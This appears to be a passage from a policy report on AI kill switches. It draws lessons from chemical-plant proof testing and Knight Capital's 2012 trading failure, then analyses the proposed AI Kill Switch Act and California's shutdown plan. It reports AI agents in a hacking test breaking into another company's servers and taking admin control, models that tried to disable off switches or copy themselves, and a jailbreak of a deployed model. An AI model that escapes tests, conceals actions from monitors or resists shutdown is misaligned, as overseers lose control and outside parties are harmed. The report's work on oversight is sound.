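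## Tested shutdown in chemical plants and electronic trading

The EU AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems, but it sets no schedule for testing the button and no limit on how often it may fail. Chemical plants have long had both. Their engineers estimate how likely an emergency shutdown is to fail when needed, which depends heavily on how often the plant tests it. Trading firms in the EU must also test their shutdown arrangements at least once a year. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no procedure for halting the software that sent its orders to the stock market. On 1 August 2012, that software malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

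### Sensor, logic and valve

When a tank is filling with petrol from a pipeline, control room staff use a level gauge to decide when to stop. A safety instrumented system is a second set of equipment that stops the filling if the level gets dangerously high, whether or not the staff have noticed. It has a sensor that detects the level, a logic solver that compares it with a set limit, and a final element that acts, in this case by closing a valve on the pipeline.

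This equipment has to be separate from the normal controls. If the two shared the control room's gauge, one stuck gauge would disable both. The trade magazine Operations Engineer quotes a definition from American chemical engineers that requires a "separate and independent" combination of parts.

When a safety valve closes for no reason, the plant loses some production and staff notice at once, but a valve that seizes open goes unnoticed until it has to close. Plants use proof tests to find such hidden faults. IEC 61511, the international standard for process plants, defines a proof test as a periodic test "to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that staff can repair the system (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*).

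IEC 61511 applies the principles of a more general standard, IEC 61508, to process plants. Both rate each shutdown function by safety integrity level (SIL). For a shutdown that a plant rarely needs, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when called on:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
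| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level is like a risk tier for a single control. Engineers estimate how often the emergency will occur and how many accidents the plant can tolerate, then use these estimates to calculate how reliable the shutdown must be.

### How often to test

Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and staff test the system every T hours and repair whatever they find. The probability that the system has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one. An emergency could come at any time between the two, so the average is half the final value:

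average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If a shutdown device has a failure rate of one per million hours and is tested yearly, the average probability that it will fail when needed is about 0.0044 (0.000001 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2). Testing it every five years instead raises that probability to about 0.022.

If the plant needs the shutdown once in ten years, it needs it 1,000 times in 10,000 years. If at most five accidents are tolerable in that time, the shutdown may fail in at most five of those 1,000 emergencies, a probability of 0.005.

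| Time between tests | Probability of failure on demand | Level | Accidents in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0044 | SIL 2 | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 8.8 |
| 5 years | 0.022 | SIL 1 | 22 |

With the same equipment, the system meets its target if it is tested every year, but not if it is tested every two or five years. At two years it still qualifies for SIL 2, so a manager who checked only the SIL would miss the problem. The longest interval that meets the target is 10,000 hours, or just under 14 months, which leaves little room to postpone a yearly test.

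The failure rate comes from experience with similar equipment. In an example from Green and Bell, a company ran 750 devices for ten years and recorded 14 dangerous failures. Dividing 14 by the 65.7 million hours of operation gives about 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours.

The simple formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, but in practice tests miss some. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists reasons. For example, testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it, and staff can't test some other parts while the plant is running or without exposing themselves to toxic material. Green and Bell add that testers may not check whether a valve closes completely.

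If the yearly test finds only 90% of hidden faults, the other 10% build up until a complete overhaul. With an overhaul every ten years, the average becomes:

0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 ≈ 0.0083

The plant would then have about eight accidents in 10,000 years on average, despite passing its test every year. To get back below five, its operators would need to overhaul the system at least every two years and five months or find a more thorough test.

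### The missing padlock at Buncefield

A test can also break the equipment. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The regulators' account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, explains that the tank had a gauge and an independent switch that should have shut the incoming pipelines automatically.

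The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. Its three alarms all depended on that reading, so none sounded. By 5:37 the tank had begun to overflow. The independent switch did nothing, because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position and nobody had fitted one. The contractors apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering. After routine tests, staff had left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

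According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, maintenance tests showed that the switch worked, but operating staff said it didn't. Both accounts could have been true if the switch worked during a test and stopped working after the testers left.

The formula above has no term for mistakes that leave the system disabled after a test, so it makes more frequent testing look like it has no downside. If one yearly test in 1,000 leaves the system disabled until the next, that adds about 0.001 to the probability of failure. In the earlier example, the total rises from 0.0044 to 0.0054, enough to miss the target.

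Good test records can expose such mistakes. Green and Bell recommend recording how the testers found the equipment and how they left it, who did the test, and whether any fault they discovered would have stopped the system working in an emergency. They also recommend that someone with the authority to order repairs review the records and check whether the response is getting slower from one test to the next.

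Results vary even in industries with decades of practice. In its 2025 figures, Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, found large differences between facilities in how well safety barriers performed. Several barriers that had fallen short of the industry's requirements were improving, and Havtil thinks better testing may be part of the reason.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Electronic trading is a closer comparison with AI because the system that has to be stopped is software. Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the firm's failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

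In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that flag activated the old function on the eighth server, where it could no longer detect when an order was complete and stop.

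The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and before any harm was done. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in another 74.

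Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account soon after the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic limit could have stopped the router almost at once. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies in another part of the firm.

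Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so incoming orders activated it there as well, which made the problem worse.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Testing existing controls can't reveal that one is missing. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data in live trading. Knight corrected that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

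### Rules for stopping a trading system

Knight was already subject to the US market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) later set more detailed requirements. The US column below follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

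| | US market access rule | EU rules for algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Reject orders above set credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated | Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
| Kill function | Not named | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange |
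| Control | The broker has direct and exclusive control of its financial limits | Compliance staff can use the kill function or always reach someone who can |
| Testing | No specific shutdown test | A yearly stress test and a yearly test of continuity arrangements, including shutdown |
| Yearly review | The broker reviews its controls, and its chief executive certifies them | The firm assesses itself, internal audit checks the report, and senior management approves it |

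In the EU, each trading firm decides who may use the kill function and must have a written policy for its use. The risk management staff who monitor trading can't report to the trader they monitor. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event, and the firm must periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. OpenAI's weekend alerts in July 2026 show why this test is useful.

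The kill function cancels only unfilled orders. At Knight, it would have left the completed trades in place, and the router would have kept producing new orders. A firm therefore also needs a way to switch off the algorithm. The EU rules require a way to do this without disrupting the market, and a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain afterwards.

For the stress test, firms double their highest trading and message volumes of the past six months. The test covers the kill function and the firm's other controls, which is sensible because a shutdown that works on a quiet afternoon might fail when a malfunctioning algorithm is sending thousands of orders a second. But the test must not affect the live system, so most firms would run it on a separate copy. At Knight, engineers would probably have put the new code on such a copy, where everything would have worked. The fault existed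 only because one live server was not set up as they believed.

Both reviews depend mainly on the firm's own staff, so they reach grade 2 on the verification scale. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, because of a drafting error that he didn't notice. Similar problems continued after Knight's failure. *Market Access Rule*, published in 2022 by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them.

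The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, coordinated a review of firms' automatic limits in 2024. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) reports that most firms had built these limits into their trading, but that their practices were "not always robust". The briefing, which isn't binding, recommends that firms consider retesting after they change the kill switch's logic or retrain a machine-learning component. ESMA expects firms to set hard limits that traders can't override, and to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent. It also wants firms' yearly self-assessments to cover each article of the rules, which would make it harder to leave out the kill function.

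The EU AI Act doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as a high-risk use, but trading firms in the EU have a clearer duty to test a shutdown than the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool will have in December 2027.

### Where the formula fails for AI

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares the shutdown mechanisms US politicians have proposed for AI with safety instrumented systems. The comparison is useful, but the failure formula depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI.

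**Random failures at a constant rate.** Valves wear out at unpredictable times, so a plant can treat each new month as about as risky as the last. Software doesn't wear out. It fails when conditions trigger a fault that has been there since an engineer introduced it. The fault in Power Peg was on Knight's servers for seven years, and yearly tests that didn't run the old function would have passed every time. Green and Bell apply their calculation only to random hardware failures. Even in a chemical plant, a safety integrity level also requires what the equipment maker ABB lists as "systematic capability", which concerns how engineers designed and built the system.

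The failure rate also changes whenever someone alters the software. If a company tests its agent's shutdown in January and gives the agent a second route to the payment system in February, the January result is weak evidence of how reliably the shutdown will work for the rest of the year.

**Independence from the emergency.** Rising petrol doesn't cause the shutoff valve to seize, but with AI, the same event can create the emergency and disable the shutdown, for example if an agent obtains an administrator's credentials. The July agents at OpenAI read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. If one emergency in ten also disabled the shutdown in the plant example, the plant would have at least 100 accidents in 10,000 years instead of 4.4, and daily testing would barely reduce that number. The only remedy is to ensure that whatever causes the emergency can't also disable the shutdown.

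The Buncefield switch only had to close a few known pipelines at one site. An AI model may be running in several data centres, and if somebody has stolen it or it has copied itself, it may also be running on computers that its developer doesn't control. Feldgoise and colleagues note that stopping an escaped agent may take both broader kill switches and more coordination between the people who control them. If five organisations must all act and each has a 95% chance of doing so in time, the whole shutdown succeeds only 77% of the time, which is too unreliable even for SIL 1.

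Petrol behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing the valve, but an AI model may recognise a shutdown drill and stop when told to. Recent models often recognise other tests. Such a drill provides almost no evidence about whether staff could stop a model that was trying to continue. In a secure environment, testers could instead tell an agent to keep working by any means it can find, then check whether cutting its access still stops it. This would be stronger evidence, although a model resisting shutdown of its own accord might try harder than one following a tester's instructions.

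**A known safe state.** A tank with its inlet closed is safe enough to leave until morning. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of positions gaining or losing value by the minute. The effect of stopping an AI system can fall anywhere between these cases. A chatbot can go offline, whereas an agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some patients without a complete file in either the old system or the new one.

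There is also too little data to estimate a failure rate for AI shutdowns. By the formula for clean trials, a company would need about 600 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a shutdown fails less than once in 200 attempts. At one drill a week, that would take more than 11 years, and the company would have changed the system many times by then. Repeating one drill 600 times in a day wouldn't help much, because the trials wouldn't be independent. A few dozen drills therefore can't support a claim of "SIL 2" for an AI kill switch.

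### What still applies

Most of the practical lessons don't depend on the formula, and the clearest is to keep the shutdown separate from the system it stops. An AI system's kill switch needs its own trigger and means of cutting access, with credentials that the system can't reach. The refund agent's spending limit, for example, should run in the payment system and count the money leaving the account, because the agent's own total could be wrong for the same reason as the refunds. A company that buys an agent should also be able to cut it off without asking the supplier, as ESMA expects of trading firms.

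A useful test covers the whole chain, from the sensor to the final element. The tester should create the condition that is supposed to trigger the shutdown, check that payments or commands actually stop, and time how long that takes. Pressing the button and seeing a message that the agent has stopped isn't enough. At least some tests should use the live system. Where that would be dangerous, staff can use a test copy after comparing it with the live system server by server, a check that would have revealed Knight's mistake.

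After the test, somebody should confirm that the shutdown is ready to work again. Engineers often switch off alerts or change permissions during a drill, and a forgotten setting could disable the shutdown, as the missing padlock did at Buncefield. A second person can check the settings in a few minutes.

AI companies should repeat shutdown tests, like tests of human reviewers, at regular intervals and after every significant change. Staff leave, passwords expire and suppliers alter their systems without telling anyone. Testing only after planned changes would also miss a change like the one at Knight, where the engineers believed all eight servers were the same.

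Knight's staff might have limited the loss if they had disconnected the router before looking for the fault. Stopping first is easier when a preset limit stops the system automatically and only a named person may restart it, as the EU rules require for repeated executions. For a system that can't safely stop at once, such as a car on a freeway, the company should work out how to stop it safely before choosing what will trigger the stop.

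AI companies could also start collecting the data they lack by recording every drill and real shutdown, including how long it took and which part failed. If companies pooled these records, they could see whether shutdowns fail more often because of a missed alert, a second route to the same account or a person who hesitated to press the button. The systems differ too much for the records to support a single failure rate.

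## Emergency shutdown of frontier models: the AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan

No US law yet requires the developer of a frontier model to be able to shut it down. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to maintain a shutdown capability and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. In November, California's government recommended similar powers for the state. The House bill has two serious gaps. It may not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, which its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it, and it doesn't require anyone to test a shutdown before an emergency.

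### Where a model can be stopped

Many copies of a frontier model run at once, often in several data centres, and customers reach them through different services. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore describe kill switches at several levels, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. At each level, an "intervention owner", who may not be the developer, has technical control of the stop. The six points below follow their approach.

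| Point | Who usually controls it | What stops | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's account | The developer, or a company that resells the model | One customer's access | That customer's harmless work |
| The service | The developer or reseller | All customers' access | Every product that depends on the service |
| The running copies | Whoever operates the servers, often a cloud company | Inference, the process by which a trained model produces answers | The developer's own work with the model |
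| The network | A data centre, an internet provider or the target of an attack | Traffic to or from chosen addresses | Other users of those addresses |
| The chips | The data centre's operator | Everything running on them | Other jobs on the same chips |
| The data centre | Its operator or power supplier | Everything in the building | Unrelated customers, perhaps including hospitals |

A stop at any of these points can be narrow or broad. A network engineer can block one address or thousands, and an operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If 200 of a service's 5 million accounts are exploiting a jailbreak, closing the whole service cuts off 24,999 harmless accounts for every harmful one. But if the jailbreak is public, closing only the 200 accounts may achieve little, because their owners can open new ones.

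The right shutdown point also depends on the incident. Closing accounts can stop a malicious customer but not agents that the developer launched for a test, because those agents don't need a customer account. The developer would have to stop the running copies or cut their network access. If someone has stolen the model's weights, the developer may not control any point where the stolen model could be shut down.

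Feldgoise and colleagues write that before officials order a shutdown, they need to know where the incident comes from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. On 13 July, Hugging Face could not have said where its attackers were coming from, so the only stop it could use was at the edge of its own network.

### What happened when two models disappeared overnight

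A month earlier, a US government order had led to a sudden stop in service. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

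Anthropic said the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Kahn (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

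Customers lost the two models for about 19 days with no notice. A company that used Fable 5 to answer 2,000 customer messages a day would have had to handle about 38,000 messages another way. It could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, if its software worked with the older model and someone was there on a Friday night to make the change.

The episode is good evidence that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from customers within hours. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could shut down a model that was causing the trouble, since nothing inside Anthropic was resisting the order.

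It also shows that a stop can be broader than necessary when the legal power behind it doesn't fit the problem. The worry was a way around the safeguards that an American could use as easily as a foreigner. The order applied only to foreigners, but it led to everyone losing access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a developer carry out a similar order without cutting off anyone else, but they would also mean collecting more personal data.

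### Who the House bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it runs such a system, or a product that contains one;
- it offers the system to others through an online service, a programming interface or something similar;
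- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

The models that a dollar threshold covers change with the price of computing. If that price halves, a model that took $120 million of computing to develop would take only $60 million, and the bill might no longer cover it even though it is just as dangerous. Read literally, the revenue condition might also leave the developer of a model that went on sale in March with no duties for it until the next January, because the model earned nothing in the previous year. The sponsors presumably meant the combined revenue from all of a company's large models.

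DHS, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' capabilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and how developers make the weights available. The agency could therefore correct both problems, but it could also narrow the bill a great deal.

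### From capability to penalty

| Step | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Capability | DHS must make rules within 90 days that require companies to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
| Report | The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Order | After a covered incident, DHS may order action in proportion to the incident's nature and immediacy; it must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
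| Response | As soon as practicable, the company preserves the weights and records, tells users as far as it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| Audit | DHS checks compliance through an audit, the system's records, an inspection or other forensic review |
| Appeal | The company may ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and may petition a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders |

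DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that a company could use when there is a credible risk of an incident. The company could slow the model down, restrict access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. California took this approach with Waymo when it barred the cars only from freeways. In the June case, Anthropic might have disabled Fable 5's help with software vulnerabilities and left the rest running. But disabling one capability depends on the safeguard that blocks it, and that safeguard had failed in June.

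The appeal is quick but one-sided. DHS, which issues the order, has five days to answer a request for reconsideration, and if it doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force in the meantime. A company could therefore wait a week after the order and get no reply. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

A $20 million fine is about 15 times the average daily revenue from the model for a company that only just meets the revenue condition, but about 15% of one day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year from its models. If a shutdown stopped all of the larger company's model revenue, paying the fine would cost it less than obeying. DHS can impose a fine only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, so in an emergency a civil action by the Attorney General is probably the more useful threat.

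### Would the July incident count?

DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
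- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking OpenAI's test of hacking ability, and OpenAI said the incident occurred "during an internal evaluation", so on a plain reading the exclusion covers it.

DHS could argue the opposite. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that are running code on another company's servers have left any such environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that this broader phrase must cover something that red-teaming doesn't. They could add that OpenAI intended the agents to solve the hacking tasks and objected only to how they did it. DHS would then point to the bill's examples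 of lost control, which include a system that alters safety restrictions without authorisation. A court might accept either argument, so it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

Another problem is that the bill may not cover the unreleased research model. The bill's duties fall on a company that offers its technology to third parties, and OpenAI didn't offer this model to anyone. OpenAI could still qualify through the models it sells, and the research model could then count as another covered system if it met the cost threshold. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise a developer could keep its most dangerous model outside the law by not releasing it.

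The bill's date may explain the poor fit. Lieu's published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors then presented the bill as an answer to both summer incidents. In an interview two weeks later, recorded in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu compared the bill to crash tests and described a flaw that appears "after you complete your model". By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during security tests. The exclusion could therefore cover the break-ins by all three developers' models.

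The June case fits the bill's criteria no better. Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but the model hadn't resisted shutdown, concealed anything or pursued its own goal, and no one had reported damage on the scale the bill requires. DHS would probably have had no power to issue an order, and the government would have had to use export controls again.

Some exclusion is justified because testers deliberately provoke sabotage and concealment, and developers would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. The drafters could still protect testing by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. An event that reached an outside company's servers would then count as an incident.

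Even with that change, the order would have come too late to stop the July attack, because DHS couldn't have known which company to address until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack. The duty to report might have done more. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 June, a month before the break-in. If the deadline had run from the alert of 27 June instead, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack, so fifteen days is too long for an attack that fast.

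### A capability that nobody has to test

The bill requires a company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop its model. It doesn't require the company to run shutdown drills, measure how long a shutdown takes, or let an outsider test the capability. DHS audits compliance only after it has issued an order and the company has confirmed that it obeyed. That audit could be thorough, since inspectors would be examining a real shutdown. Until then, the evidence might be no better than a written procedure, which is grade 1 on the verification scale.

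Another clause weakens the incentive to test, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a company that tests its kill switch every month and repairs what it finds. But it equally protects a company that never tests, discovers during an emergency that the switch doesn't work, and repairs it three weeks later.

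DHS might solve this in its rules by deciding that a company hasn't "maintained" a capability unless it has tested it recently. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, which could recommend drills. A firmer solution would be to require periodic tests in the bill itself, like those chemical plants and EU trading firms must already carry out. The tests should cover every shutdown point the company expects to use, including those a cloud company controls.

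### California's second attempt

California's legislators tried to require a shutdown capability two years before the House bill. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping training as well as use, so the clause would have applied to unreleased models. The bill also placed duties on computing providers and auditors, whereas California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, binds only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

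After the summer's incidents, Newsom returned to the idea. His executive order of 18 September didn't require a kill switch but asked experts to consider one alongside independent audits, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out its main recommendations:

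- The state, instead of the companies, sets baseline safety standards.
- Companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies report more kinds of safety incident and develop verified "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models.
- The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

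Two of these would fill gaps in the House bill. First, independent checks would begin during training, so they could cover a test like OpenAI's. The governor's office cites models' escapes from test environments as a reason for the plan. Second, someone would have to verify the shutdown arrangements before an emergency. How much this adds depends on what "verified" comes to mean in law. An assessor might only have to read the protocol, or might have to watch a shutdown work, which would be grade 3 evidence.

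In California, Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Legislators could assign these assessors to witness drills.

### Where the proposals stand

None of the shutdown proposals is law. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in 2026, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. California's recommendations also need legislation, and Newsom's term ends the same month, so the decision will fall to a new governor.

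Several other proposals overlap with these. Feldgoise and colleagues point to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a separate kill switch bill from Representative Tom Kean. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), drafted in July, defines a frontier model as one developed using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike a dollar limit, this threshold doesn't change with the price of computing. The draft also provides for independent verification organisations.

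In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill, California might lose the power to order a shutdown before using it. Blocking a release wouldn't stop a model that its developer is still testing.

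### Who should hold the power

In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The House bill addresses these questions, but some of its provisions give officials a lot of discretion. Its definition of lost control covers a system that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context", with no minimum harm, or conceals any action from a monitor. If one agent session in 100,000 involved some small concealment, a company running a million sessions a day would have ten covered incidents daily, and each would entitle DHS to consider an order. At that rate, a government that wanted to punish an AI company for political reasons could soon find a pretext.

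The reply is that the government already has a blunter power in export controls, which it used in June to force two models offline with a letter that lacked specifics. Under the House bill, officials would have to identify an incident, consult two other parts of the government, act proportionately, report to Congress and defend the order in court. These requirements are an improvement on export controls, although the bill wouldn't stop a future administration from using export controls anyway. A fixed expiry date would add more protection than any of these steps. If an order lapsed after, say, seven days unless a court extended it, officials could still act at once but would soon have to show their evidence to a judge.

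**Services that depend on the model.** A hospital, a bank and thousands of small companies may all rely on one model, and shutting it down could hurt more people than the incident itself. The bill would require DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But when DHS issues an order, the action would only have to be proportionate to the incident, and DHS wouldn't have to weigh the harm from stopping the model. The drafters should add that requirement. Moving users to an earlier version, which the bill lists among its graduated measures, would often be the best compromise if that version doesn't have the same fault. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* treats the bill partly as a question of business risk, and a company whose product depends on one model should find out what happens when it loses access before a shutdown is ordered.

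**Open-weight copies.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't recall it. Lieu has said that the bill as written doesn't affect these models, though he might later include them in an alert system. Critics can fairly object that the bill would then regulate the models that are already easiest to stop, while attackers switch to models that nobody can stop. This is a strong argument against relying on kill switches alone, but they are still worth having. The break-ins that prompted the bill involved closed models, which their developers could have stopped, and some large users of open-weight models depend on a cloud company that can disconnect them. Under the bill's text, a company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model might also be covered, even if Lieu didn't intend that.

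DHS can issue an order only after an incident "has occurred". For loss of control or concealment, this may still be early, because neither has to cause harm to count as an incident. For misuse, it is very late. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals, DHS might have to wait for the tenth death or for damage to reach $100 million. *The FRONTIER Act* defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending", and a shutdown power tied to those words could apply before anyone died. But officials would then be acting on predictions, which are harder for a court to check and easier to abuse. A sensible compromise would let officials order mild, reversible measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability, when there is evidence of a credible risk, and reserve full shutdown for incidents that have already begun.

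Some supporters, such as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argue that the companies would benefit too, because developers who can stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. Developers would hardly need a law if those benefits were enough to motivate them. The better reason for a law is that much of the harm can fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents.

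### Stopping a model without its cooperation

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that in controlled tests, some models have tried to disable their off switch or copy themselves elsewhere. Researchers dispute whether the models were driven to keep running or were only trying to finish a task under confusing or artificial instructions. A shutdown mechanism must work in either case, since an agent that keeps working because it misread an instruction does the same damage as one that wants to survive.

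This means no step in the shutdown may depend on the model. That rules out typed instructions, a shutdown program that the agent has permission to edit, and one that waits for the agent to save its work. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server, so they could have changed a shutdown command stored there.

The House bill treats interference with a shutdown instruction as an incident in itself, but it doesn't require the shutdown to be independent of the model. DHS could add this to its rules. It could also require a second stop at a different level, so that if a model interferes with the first, somebody can still cut off its access to the network or its chips. If a developer rents its servers, a cloud company will usually control the second stop. The developer would need an agreement with that company about who may give the order, how staff will confirm that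 it is genuine, and how quickly they must act, including at night and on weekends.

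## How each control should grow stronger from tier to tier

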